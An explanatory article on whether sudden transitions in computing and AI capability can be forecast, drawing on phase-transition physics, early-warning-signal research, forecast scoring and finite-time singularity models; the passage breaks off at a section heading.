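# Whether abrupt transitions in computing and AI progress can be forecast in advance

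## What counts as an abrupt transition, and what counts as forecasting one

An abrupt transition is a change in a quantity's level or rate of progress that is large and fast compared with earlier changes. In computing, the quantity may be the speed of processors, the price of a calculation, or the score of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a test. Such quantities often improve steadily for years, and people plan by projecting the trend forward, but sometimes the pace changes. An AI system also sometimes gains an ability within a short stretch of its training, the process in which a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give one reason for wanting to know beforehand: if AI models acquire abilities without any prior signal, they may move from one class of risk to another before anyone can prepare.

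*Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), defines an abrupt change as one substantially faster than the typical rate of change in the system's history. By this standard, a doubling in two years is unusually fast for a quantity that has grown by 3% a year, but normal for one that has doubled every two years for decades. For the climate, the glossary also requires that the change take a few decades or less, persist for at least a few decades, and have substantial impacts. Researchers who study computing have to choose similar limits, and they will find fewer transitions if they require a tenfold jump than if they require a doubling.

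### Phase transitions in physics

Much of the vocabulary for sudden change comes from physics. When a glass of water cools from 6 °C to 2 °C, its density stays at almost exactly 1 gram per cubic centimetre, but when the water freezes, its density drops to about 0.917. Freezing is a phase transition, a sharp change in a system's collective behaviour when a control parameter crosses a critical value. The behaviour is collective because a single water molecule cannot freeze. The control parameter is the slowly changing condition that drives the system towards the transition, in this case temperature. The order parameter is the measured quantity whose sudden change marks the transition, and density can serve as the order parameter here.

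*More is the Same* (Kadanoff, 2009) divides phase transitions into two kinds. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous (or "second-order") transition, it starts to change at the critical value without a jump. A magnet shows both kinds. As iron heats up, its magnetisation, which is the order parameter, shrinks smoothly to zero at a critical temperature, which is a continuous transition. Below that temperature, slowly reversing an external magnetic field makes the magnetisation flip direction, which is a first-order transition.

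For forecasting, the two kinds have very different prospects, and a little algebra shows why. Landau theory, named after the physicist Lev Landau, assigns to each value m of the order parameter a number S(m), which one can picture as the height of a landscape. The system settles in the lowest valley. A simple landscape for a continuous transition is

S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u greater than zero,

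where r depends on the control parameter. While r is positive, the only valley lies at m = 0. Once r turns negative, that valley becomes a hump and two new valleys open at m = ±√(−r/u). With u = 1, the new valleys lie at 0.1 when r is −0.01, at 0.2 when r is −0.04 and at 0.5 when r is −0.25, so the order parameter grows from nothing. Before the transition, r is also the curvature of the valley floor. As r approaches zero the floor flattens and random disturbances carry the system further from the bottom. The variance of these excursions is proportional to 1/r, and so doubles when r falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This is the kind of change that early warning signals try to pick up.

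A first-order transition needs a landscape with competing valleys:

S(m) = (r/2)m² − (w/4)m⁴ + (v/6)m⁶, with w and v greater than zero.

Suppose w = 4 and v = 3, and consider only positive m. When r falls below 4/3, a second valley appears, shallower than the one at zero. At r = 1 the second valley lies at m = 1 and the two are equally deep. Below r = 1 the second valley is deeper, so the lowest point jumps from 0 to 1. But the curvature of the old valley is still 1 at the jump, and it remains a valley until r reaches zero, so the large swings that precede a continuous transition need not appear. The system may also stay in the old valley after the other has become deeper, as clean water can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point until something starts the first crystal. In that case, knowing the exact critical value of r is not enough to predict when the system will change.

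Lavie and colleagues found both kinds in a very small neural network, a program built from many simple connected units that learns from examples. It had one layer of attention, the component a language model uses to weigh the other positions in a text as it processes each one. Its task was to output the symbol before each symbol in a sequence. The control parameter was the number of training examples, and the order parameter measured how strongly the attention singled out the preceding symbol. They derived the transition on paper and then checked it with ordinary training. With softmax attention, the standard form, the copying pattern appeared suddenly at about 300 examples and the error fell abruptly. With linear attention, a simplified form, the network first went through a continuous transition in which it began to weigh all positions equally. Copying then grew through what physicists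 call a crossover, a rapid but smooth change without a critical point.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the continuous transition has precursors in principle, while the first-order jump need not have any. Both occurred on the same task, so an observer could not have told from the task alone whether there would be a warning. This result is for a minimal network, though, and nobody has an equally complete landscape for a large commercial model.

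### Where the analogy loosens

Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff argues that the equations for a finite system add up a finite number of smooth terms, and such a sum is itself smooth. Physicists took a while to accept this. At a 1937 meeting, they could not agree whether the theory could account for a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

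Transitions in finite systems get steeper as the systems get larger. Suppose N tiny magnets always point the same way and turn together. Their average magnetisation in a weak field h, in suitable units, is tanh(Nh), a smooth curve from −1 to 1. At h = 0.01 it is 0.01 for one magnet, 0.76 for a hundred and practically 1 for ten thousand. A glass of water has so many molecules that the slope is indistinguishable from a jump. In a small network or an industry of a few dozen firms, the slope may be visible, and how sudden a change looks depends partly on how often somebody measures it.

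Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe how AI research adapted the physical terms. Training time, learning rate or model size takes the place of temperature, and accuracy on new examples may take the place of magnetisation. Hong and Hong repeat a caution from an earlier review that a network in training is far from the equilibrium the physical theory assumes, so "phase transition" is often a metaphor. They trained a small language model, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, on Shakespeare's text and found that word length, vocabulary and related statistics shifted together early in training, while the usual error curves showed no break. The shift may well be real, but it is hard to call it a phase transition, because a phase transition should sharpen in larger models and they tested only one size. The choice of measure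 can also make a steady gain look abrupt.

Emergence is a broader concept than phase transition because it covers any qualitative change that comes from having more of something, whether or not the change is sharp. When enough uranium is packed closely together, a chain reaction starts at a critical mass. This is emergence through a phase transition, with the amount of uranium as the control parameter. Specialised trades also appear only when a population becomes large and dense enough, but they appear gradually, with a part-time blacksmith, then a full-time one, then several. Both outcomes might surprise someone who had seen only the small version, but only the first is abrupt. Showing that larger AI models can do things that smaller ones cannot therefore demonstrates emergence, but not how abruptly the ability appeared.

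### Four patterns with one name

Writers on computing use "phase transition" for at least four patterns, each illustrated below with a short series of numbers. The first series is ordered by a control parameter and the other three by year.

| Pattern | Example series | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| True phase transition | Density of water at 6, 4, 2, −2 and −4 °C: 1.000, 1.000, 1.000, 0.917, 0.917 | An order parameter changes sharply at a critical value |
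| Jump in level | 10, 20, 30, 80, 90, 100 | Five years' progress arrives in one, then the old pace returns |
| Trend break | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 100 | The yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20 and stays there |
| Smooth super-exponential growth | 10, 11.1, 12.5, 14.3, 16.7, 20, 25, 33.3, 50, 100 | One unchanging formula produces the whole series |

A trend break, in the loose sense, is a date at which the fitted slope or level of a time series changes. After a jump in level, the lead over the old trend stays constant, while after a change in slope it grows every year. The two are hard to tell apart at first. In the yearly series 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, the last gain is unusual. If the next value is 70, the series has jumped, but if it is 80, the slope may have changed. With noisy data, it may take several more years to tell which happened.

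For quantities that grow by percentages, analysts look for breaks in the logarithm. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 seems to take off when drawn on an ordinary scale, yet it doubles at every step and its logarithm is a straight line. Super-exponential growth bends upwards even on the logarithmic scale, because the percentage rate itself keeps rising without bound. The series in the table follows the formula 100/(10 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. Its yearly growth climbs from 11% to 100%, and the last step looks like a revolution, although nothing about the process has changed. (The formula reaches infinity in year 10, so it must fail by then.)

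Such a series would be the easiest to forecast if its formula were known, but the early values rarely identify the formula. Constant growth of 13.6% a year matches the first five numbers to within 4%, which is less than the error in many measurements. By the last year in the table, constant growth gives about 32 instead of the true formula's 100.

### What a forecast can state

A person may forecast whether a transition will occur, when it will occur, how large it will be, or what effects it will have, and success at one does not imply success at another. Physicists know that supercooled water will freeze and how much its density will fall, but not exactly when this will happen. A company planning a larger AI model knows roughly when training will end but may know much less about which new tasks the model will be able to perform.

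Earthquake science has strict terms for these differences. The United States Geological Survey page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* reserves "prediction" for a statement that gives the time, place and magnitude. By that standard, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Seismologists can still give useful probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles region within 30 years, and a 31% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. These figures give the likelihood of an earthquake of a given size, but they narrow its date only to a 30-year period.

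An advance forecast is a statement, made before an event, that gives its occurrence, time or size and can later be scored. The scoring requirement excludes many vague statements. Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* gives the example "there will be an earthquake tomorrow at 7:45 AM", which is worthless because it is almost sure to come true somewhere. "AI progress will speed up at some point" has the same defect. We could score a forecast such as "The yearly growth of this index, below 15% in each of the past five years, will exceed 30% in 2028, with a probability of 20%". One such forecast proves little either way, but among many forecasts given at 20%, about a fifth should come true.

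Detecting a transition while it is happening is different from forecasting it. Earthquake early warning, for example, starts after the earthquake has begun. Instruments register the shaking near its source and send alerts to places the waves have yet to reach, giving people there seconds to tens of seconds of warning. (In the theory of tipping points, by contrast, an early warning signal is a statistic meant to show that a transition is near before it happens.) Describing a transition afterwards is the easiest of the three. An analyst who can see the whole series can choose the date that makes the break look clearest, but that choice is no evidence that anyone could have named the date beforehand.

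We can compare these cases by lead time, the interval between a warning and the event. Lead time is negative when people recognise the event only afterwards. An analyst who waits for three years of data at the new slope before accepting a trend break has a lead time of about minus three years. The lead time needed depends on the response. Ten seconds is enough to get under a table, but writing a law takes longer.

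### How to judge a warning method

A method that gave long lead times would still be of little use if it constantly raised false alarms. According to the USGS, most proposed earthquake precursors, such as swarms of small tremors, radon in well water or restless animals, frequently occur without an earthquake following. Several decades ago, small tremors and odd animal behaviour led to a forecast in China, and many people slept outdoors and survived the earthquake that followed. The country's next large earthquake had no precursors, and thousands died. Counting only the first case would make the method look more reliable than it is.

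A fair test of a forecasting method counts four things: transitions it predicted (hits), transitions it missed, false alarms, and periods with neither a transition nor an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of periods without a transition in which the method signaled one. The base rate is how often transitions happen, and it affects the share of alarms that are correct more than most people expect.

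Suppose that one year in twenty has a transition, and that a method catches 90% of transitions and raises false alarms in 10% of quiet years. In 1,000 years there are 50 transitions, of which it catches 45. There are also 950 quiet years, in 95 of which it gives a false alarm. It thus issues 140 warnings and is right in 45 of them, or 32%. In general, with hit rate h, false alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of warnings that are right is

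hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

A warning raises the chance of a transition from 5% to 32%. Only 5 of the 860 years without a warning contain a transition, so the absence of a warning lowers the chance to about 0.6%. Whether a warning that is right about one time in three deserves action depends on how much of a burden the action is, and sleeping outdoors for a few nights is a small one.

Reducing false alarms would improve this method far more than catching more transitions. If it caught every transition, the share of its warnings that are correct would rise only to 34%. If it kept its hit rate and cut false alarms from 10% to 1%, the share would rise to 83%. If transitions occurred in only one year in a hundred, 8% of the original method's warnings would be correct. The percentage of years that a method classifies correctly is a poor guide, because someone who never issues a warning would be right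 in 95% of years in the original example, compared with 90% for the method.

Earthquakes are frequent enough for seismologists to estimate such rates. About 5% of earthquakes, for instance, are followed within a week by a larger one nearby, so anyone who treated each earthquake as a warning of a larger one would be wrong about 19 times in 20. Electronic computing is only about eight decades old and has had few large transitions, so the same rates are harder to estimate. Even if a method raised no false alarms in 20 independent years without a transition, its actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 14%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, with the hit rate and base rate of the example, only a quarter of its warnings would be right.

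## Warning signals before tipping points: the theory and its tests

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. A lake that clears within a week of a storm might need a month once fertiliser from nearby fields has brought it close to turning green permanently. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and most early warning signals rely on it. To detect it, an observer needs only a record of fluctuations, not a model of the lake. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued that similar symptoms can appear in ecosystems, the climate, financial markets and the brain, because very different systems behave alike near a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in a control parameter creates, destroys or destabilises a system's steady states. If so, the method might also suit computing,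 where nobody has reliable equations.

### Why recovery slows near a fold

Let x be a system's distance from its steady state. The system drifts back at a speed proportional to x, while random disturbances keep pushing it away:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW,

where λ is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the disturbances, and dW is a fresh random push at each instant, with variance dt. Without disturbances, x would shrink by the factor a = exp(−λΔt) over an interval Δt. With them, each measurement equals a times the previous one plus a random remainder that has built up in the meantime. The remainder has variance σ²(1 − a²)/(2λ) and is independent of the previous measurement.

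Once the system has run for a long time, its variance V is the same at the start and the end of an interval. Hence V = a²V + σ²(1 − a²)/(2λ), which gives

V = σ²/(2λ).

The lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next, equals a = exp(−λΔt) because the remainder does not contribute to it.

If the recovery rate λ falls from 1 to 0.1 and measurements are one time unit apart, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Half of a disturbance then takes 6.9 time units to fade instead of 0.7, so new disturbances add to what remains of old ones. In the version Scheffer and colleagues use, where one shock of fixed size arrives per interval, the same fall in λ raises the variance only 4.8 times, so the direction of the change is more dependable than its amount. Stronger disturbances would also raise the variance but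 leave the autocorrelation unchanged, which is a reason to measure both.

The recovery rate goes to zero at a fold bifurcation, where a stable and an unstable steady state meet and vanish. The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = μ − x².

For positive μ it has steady states at √μ and −√μ. To see what happens near the upper one, put x = √μ + ε, where ε is a small disturbance. Then dε/dt = −2√μ ε − ε². The last term is negligible when ε is small, so the disturbance fades at the rate λ = 2√μ. Near −√μ, by contrast, disturbances grow. As μ falls to zero the two states meet and λ reaches zero, and for negative μ there is no steady state left and x falls without limit. (In a real system, some other steady state would eventually stop the fall.)

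The table follows μ from 0.25 down towards the fold, with measurements one time unit apart.

| Share of the way to the fold | μ | Recovery rate λ | Variance, relative to the start | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.90 |

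Much of the warning comes late. If μ fell at a steady pace over a century, the variance would take 75 years to double and would reach ten times its first value only in year 99. The system would probably have tipped by then. In the landscape picture, the hump that keeps the system in its valley is (4/3)μ^(3/2) high. This height shrinks a thousandfold between the first row and the last, so an ordinary disturbance may carry the system over the hump well before μ reaches zero. Scheffer and colleagues therefore treat a rising indicator as a warning but concede that "the actual moment of a transition remains difficult to predict". They add that the same signals may precede thresholds at which a system changes fast but without a jump, so forecasters cannot tell from slowing down how abrupt the change will be.

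### Transitions without slowing down

The theory applies to a system that drifts slowly towards a bifurcation. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, distinguish this case from noise-induced and rate-induced tipping.

In noise-induced tipping, a rare run of disturbances pushes the system over the hump while the control parameter λ stays constant, so there is no slowing down to detect. First-order transitions in the Landau landscape can happen early this way.

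In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too quickly for the system to follow, although it would be stable if they stopped changing at any point. A small modification of the fold equation shows how. Let the steady state itself move, so that

dx/dt = μ − (x − c)²,

with c rising at speed v. Measured from c, the position y = x − c obeys dy/dt = (μ − v) − y². With μ = 0.25, the system keeps up as long as v stays below 0.25, and falls ever further behind at any higher speed. Yet if someone froze c at any value, the steady state would still be there, with a recovery rate of 1. If v jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, the fluctuations before the jump show no trend that could have given it away.

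A large external shock also comes without warning, and Scheffer and colleagues state that the signals cannot detect a shift caused by a fast, permanent change in external conditions. A new algorithm would be such a shock to everyone except the team developing it.

### Experiments and field records

To look for slowing down in a record, researchers usually remove the long-term trend and compute the variance and autocorrelation within a window that moves along the series. They summarise each indicator's trend with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of values in rising order minus the number in falling order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, five values with one pair out of order have nine rising pairs and one falling pair, so τ is 0.8. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so an indicator can drift upwards for a long time by chance. A high τ is therefore weak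 evidence unless researchers compare it with values from systems that are not approaching a tipping point.

In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), John Drake and Blaine Griffen fed some of their many separate populations of water fleas at a constant rate and gradually cut the food of others until they died out. Compared with the populations fed at a constant rate, the deteriorating ones showed critical slowing down about eight generations before the point beyond which extinction was almost certain.

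Stephen Carpenter and colleagues, in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), tested for warning signals in a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added large predatory fish to a lake dominated by small fish, and they monitored an unaltered lake nearby. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The test was a success, but the lead time is counted to the end of the transition, and the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. The experimenters also knew what was driving the change and in which direction.

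Results are much weaker for lakes that researchers did not deliberately disturb. Gsell (2016) tested four common indicators on long records from five freshwater ecosystems with documented sudden shifts. Indicators rose before several of the shifts, in some cases years ahead, but their reliability varied and they seldom agreed. Choosing suitable data also required knowing what drove each ecosystem, so the indicators lose much of their appeal as generic signals.

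*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton at several levels of the food chain in lakes around the world. It found few changes that qualified as critical transitions, and most indicators predicted abrupt change no better than chance. The signals may have failed partly because the theory did not apply. A lake can change suddenly without passing a bifurcation, and then there is no reason to expect its recovery from disturbances to slow beforehand.

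### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many early successes came from records of past collapses. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes, including the shift 34 million years ago from a tropical Earth to one with an ice-covered Antarctica. Autocorrelation rose significantly before all eight, but the analysts chose these records because they contained a transition.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this choice to a mistake in a Californian criminal case. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. But several people among millions of inhabitants may match, so the chance that a matching person is innocent can be much higher than the chance that a random person matches.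 The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. Similarly, finding rising variance before most known collapses does not establish that rising variance usually leads to a collapse.

To measure the bias, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that holds steady when it is large but dies out if it drops below a threshold. They kept every condition constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, but in 266 runs the population collapsed purely by chance. They took the 500 observations before each collapse and computed variance and autocorrelation in a moving window of 250 observations. Both indicators were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, and in many cases they rose strongly.

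This happens because a population that is pulled strongly back towards its normal size can reach the threshold only through a rapid string of unlucky losses. The values in that string are far from the average and close to their neighbours, so they raise both statistics if the string fills enough of the window.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that these warnings were not correct, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the warning appeared. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a sequel, extends the point to any unusually large excursion, which will raise the variance whether or not a transition follows.

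A stricter method did better in the simulation. Boettiger and Hastings fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a fold, with one number for its movement towards the fold, and that number did not differ from zero in any of the 266 collapses. This protection against false alarms depends on the assumption that any real danger would come from a fold. Their *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) shows that variance and autocorrelation can be unreliable even when the assumed model is correct, and recommends estimating the trade-off between missed events and false alarms before using a signal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a recent review, also recommends stating the probability that a transition is approaching rather than declaring that a signal is present. Replicated experiments avoid the bias because the experimenter counts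 every population, including those that survive.

### Dating a climate tipping point

It also seems possible to estimate when a tipping point will come by projecting a falling recovery rate forward to zero. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen did this in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). The circulation is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. They used sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in for its strength and estimated that it would collapse in about 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

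The fold equation shows how sensitive such a projection can be to errors in λ. Since λ = 2√μ, λ² falls at a steady rate when μ does. Suppose that λ is 1 per year in one fifty-year record and 0.8 in the next. Then λ² has dropped from 1 to 0.64, and at that rate it will reach zero 89 years after the middle of the second record. But an estimate of λ from a record of T years has a standard error of about √(2λ/T), however frequent the measurements, and for the second record this is 0.18. If the true value for that record were one standard error lower, at 0.62, the fold would be 31 years away, and if it were one standard error higher, at 0.98, the fold would be about 1,200 years away.

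In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues found a similar spread in the real data. The same kind of calculation put the collapse anywhere from 2050 to 8065, depending on the temperature record and the assumptions they chose. The circulation may still be losing stability and could collapse this century, but researchers cannot predict the date from the historical record. Most data series on AI are far shorter than this record.

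### Neural-network detectors

Neural networks may be able to find features of a fluctuating record other than variance and autocorrelation that warn of tipping. But they need thousands of examples, and few real systems have tipped even twice while someone was measuring them. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, proposed training on simulations. Near a bifurcation, even a system with many variables follows one of a few simple equations, known as normal forms. These include the fold equation; the transcritical form, dx/dt = μx − x², in which two steady states exchange stability; and the Hopf form, in which a steady state gives way to oscillation. A network trained on enough random systems of these types might detect an approaching bifurcation in a system that was not in its training data.

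Bury and colleagues generated a large library of random equations and used it to train a network to predict, from data before a bifurcation, which of the three types was coming, if any. They tested it on 268 series from three mathematical models and three real systems: ancient climates, ancient losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, and a heated tube that starts to hum. The network clearly outperformed both variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. It only matched autocorrelation for ancient climates, and all three methods did little better than guessing when given the number of infected people in an epidemic model. The network also usually identified the right type of bifurcation, which the older indicators cannot do.

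These are good results on unseen systems, but the real systems were favourable cases. Bury and colleagues selected them because earlier researchers had reported slowing down in each. Results from a similar detector, EWSNet, show how much the choice of test systems can matter. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that EWSNet, their network, reliably predicted real transitions in climate and in animal populations. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues, a group that included Deb, applied it to their lakes, and it performed poorly. Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2023) reported more success in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*. They trained a network only on simulated magnets and tested it on climate systems, where it often beat the conventional indicators.

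In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained a neural network to detect another warning signal, flickering, in which disturbances throw a system back and forth between two steady states before it settles in the new one. They used 2,000 simulated series with flickering and 2,000 without, each at least 5,000 steps long, and tested the network on six equations not used in training. They also included series that could be mistaken for flickering because the disturbances temporarily grew stronger. Variance rose in both kinds of series, so it was barely useful for distinguishing them, whereas the network distinguished them successfully.

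On real data, the detector recognised flickering in three of five series: the body temperatures of two dormice about to hibernate and a sediment record of the drying of Africa several thousand years ago. It missed the flickering in two other dormice. All five series ended in a transition, so they can't be used to estimate how often the detector would raise a false alarm on real data. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also had to stretch the series to the required length by filling in points along straight lines between measurements, which added no new information.

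*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) presents a detector that estimates the value of the control parameter at which a system will tip, rather than only giving a warning. The detector accepts measurements taken at irregular intervals, which would be useful for computing. However, someone has to identify the control parameter and record it alongside the system's state, and the test series from simulated systems had 250 to 500 points each.

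The most flexible of these detectors is TipPFN, which Sevinchan and colleagues trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks. In each task, the network estimates how far a system is from its bifurcation, on a scale from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the bifurcation). Without further training, it can also use up to three earlier episodes from the same system as examples, each labelled with the distance. Sevinchan and colleagues compared it with older methods on 15 datasets. They scored each method by the probability that it rated a series approaching a transition as riskier than one that was not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

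| Data | TipPFN, no earlier episodes | TipPFN, two earlier episodes | Bury and colleagues' network | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 sets | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Simulated ocean circulation, rate-induced tipping | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Extinction of water fleas | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Epileptic seizures in patients | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

TipPFN was trained only on bifurcations, so its success with rate-induced tipping is impressive. But without the earlier episodes, it tended to rate the dangerous ocean series as safer than the others, as did the other two methods. No method was useful on seizures, although Scheffer and colleagues had cited a seizure in which variance rose minutes beforehand as a promising example.

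The comparison somewhat favors TipPFN. In the simulated systems, it had access to extra variables with some information about the control parameter, while the single-series methods did not. The older networks also need inputs of at least 500 points, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to pad or stretch windows of at most 128 points. Still, the general pattern is credible that detectors trained on simulations often transfer to new simulated systems, but much less evenly to real ones.

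The dependence on earlier episodes is a serious obstacle to forecasting AI. A biologist can starve a second population of water fleas and record what happens, but nobody has records of several previous AI industries that went through the transition in question, showing how far each was from it at every date. Sevinchan and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when the examples came from a different random version of the same simulated system, so the history of steam engines or railways is unlikely to be a good substitute.

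### Do computing data meet the conditions?

Critical slowing down is a property of a system near a steady state, but the capability of AI systems has been rising. An analyst can subtract a trend and study the remainders, but the result then depends on the trend chosen. For example, if the best straight line is subtracted from eleven yearly values of the smooth curve t², with t running from −5 to 5, the remainders have an autocorrelation of 0.55, even though the series contains no disturbances to recover from. An analyst who fits a straight line to smooth acceleration can therefore mistake it for critical slowing down.

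It is also unclear what would count as recovery. If one AI model scores far above the trend, its successor will normally build on it, so there is no reason to expect scores to fall back. Many capability series show only the best score so far, so they can never go down. On tests with a maximum score, variance also shrinks as scores bunch together near the top, which has nothing to do with stability.

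A rise in autocorrelation is also hard to detect with few observations. The standard error of an autocorrelation a, estimated from n measurements, is about √((1 − a²)/n). If the recovery rate λ halves from 1 to 0.5 per interval between the first 20 and the last 20 of 40 evenly spaced model releases, the true autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. The difference is 0.24, but the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.27. Each half would need more than 100 releases for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Real releases come at irregular intervals, which makes detection harder because exp(−λΔt) changes with the gap Δt between measurements even when λ stays the same.

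Simulation studies use far more data. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, studied networks of oscillators that start to move in step once the coupling between them is strong enough. They could anticipate the transition by watching only four or five oscillators out of one or two hundred, which is encouraging for anyone who can observe only part of a system. But they held each coupling strength fixed, let the system settle, and then recorded 1,500 observations. An analyst of AI progress gets perhaps a few models at each level of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), and cannot stop the industry from changing while collecting more.

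Finally, the driver has to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers from a disturbance. If the driver is spending on training, and it doubles every year while the effects of a disturbance last for a two-year product cycle, spending quadruples before one disturbance has faded. Rate-induced tipping is then at least as plausible as a slow approach to a fold, and an indicator of slowing recovery could stay flat until the change had begun.

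Some parts of computing fit the theory better. Engineers can measure a power grid or a network of servers many times a second while its load rises gradually. In a test on records from before a blackout, TipPFN's estimate signalled instability two minutes before the failure became apparent. A single training run of a neural network also yields thousands of measurements, so it is a more promising place to look for precursors than the history of the industry. Markets in technology shares have plenty of data too, but Scheffer and colleagues point out that traders who discover a predictable pattern will profit from it and so remove it. This problem applies both to slowing down and to the log-periodic wobbles that some physicists report in bubbles.

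### A simulated threshold for AI

Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, tried to apply the idea of a critical threshold to AI. They hypothesized that an AI system that becomes too complex may turn unstable, shifting from steady improvement to erratic performance. They tested a way of detecting this shift with an agent-based simulation, a program in which many simple units follow set rules. Each unit represented an AI system's score, between 0 and 1, on one benchmark (a standard test).

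The scores start at random values up to 0.7. At each step a score P rises by a random gain divided by 1 + P, so progress slows a little as scores improve. Once the average passes 0.8, each score instead moves up or down at random, with no tendency to improve. Susnjak and colleagues had no empirical basis for choosing 0.8 and call it an "arbitrary marker". Their detector raises an alarm when the spread of the scores changes faster than a set limit. They tuned this limit on one set of runs and tested it on new ones.

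An alarm counted as correct if it came within ten steps after the threshold. The detector was right in 62.8% of test runs with two benchmarks, 86.4% with five, 88.2% with ten and 95.5% with twenty. The lead time is therefore zero or negative, so the method detects a transition but does not forecast it. It could hardly forecast one, because below 0.8 the simulated scores follow the same rule however close the threshold is. They show no slowing down, so they give no warning to an observer who does not already know the threshold.

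In the journal version of the paper, Susnjak and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with two established techniques. One, CUSUM, adds up deviations from the expected value until the total passes a limit. The other estimates a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical paths move apart. They concluded that the methods can pick up different signs of instability, from abrupt shifts to gradually increasing volatility.

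A simulation like this can help design a monitoring system. It shows, for example, that two benchmarks are too few to detect the change quickly and that twenty may be enough, if volatility rises as the rules prescribe. It cannot provide evidence that real AI systems have such a threshold, because the programmers wrote the threshold and the volatility into the rules. Every simulated system crossed the threshold, so the accuracy figures do not measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm about an AI system that kept improving without crossing one.

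## Curves that reach infinity on a given date

Early warning signals depend on fluctuations around a steady state, which computing may not have. Some forecasters use acceleration instead. They fit past data with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time, called a finite-time singularity, and treat that time as the date of a transition. The curve must stop fitting the data before then, but its defenders believe the date is still informative.

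### From a growth law to a date

Suppose that a quantity A, such as a population or the output of an economy, grows according to

dA/dt = kA^r,

where k is a positive constant. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate kA^(r−1) rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. Dividing by A^r and integrating from the starting value A₀ gives

A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r) = k(r − 1)t.

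As A becomes infinite, A^(1−r) shrinks to zero, because 1 − r is negative. This happens at

t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)).

With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population that grows by 2% a year and so doubles in 34.7 years. If its growth rate then jumps to 4%, the next doubling takes 17.3 years, the one after that 8.7, and infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years. (If the growth rate rises continuously instead of in jumps, t* is only 50 years.)

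The formula also equals 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. Once an analyst has chosen r, the date therefore depends only on g. The date is also sensitive to r. With A₀ = k = 1, t* is 10 for r = 1.10, 20 for r = 1.05 and 100 for r = 1.01. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows that t* grows without limit as r approaches 1.

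Early data barely distinguish these cases. At t = 1, A is 2.87 with r = 1.10 and 2.79 with r = 1.05, a difference of 3%. If the unit of time is a decade, an analyst with ten years of data accurate to 5% could not tell whether A would reach infinity in another 90 years or another 190.

### The population "doomsday" of 13 November 2026

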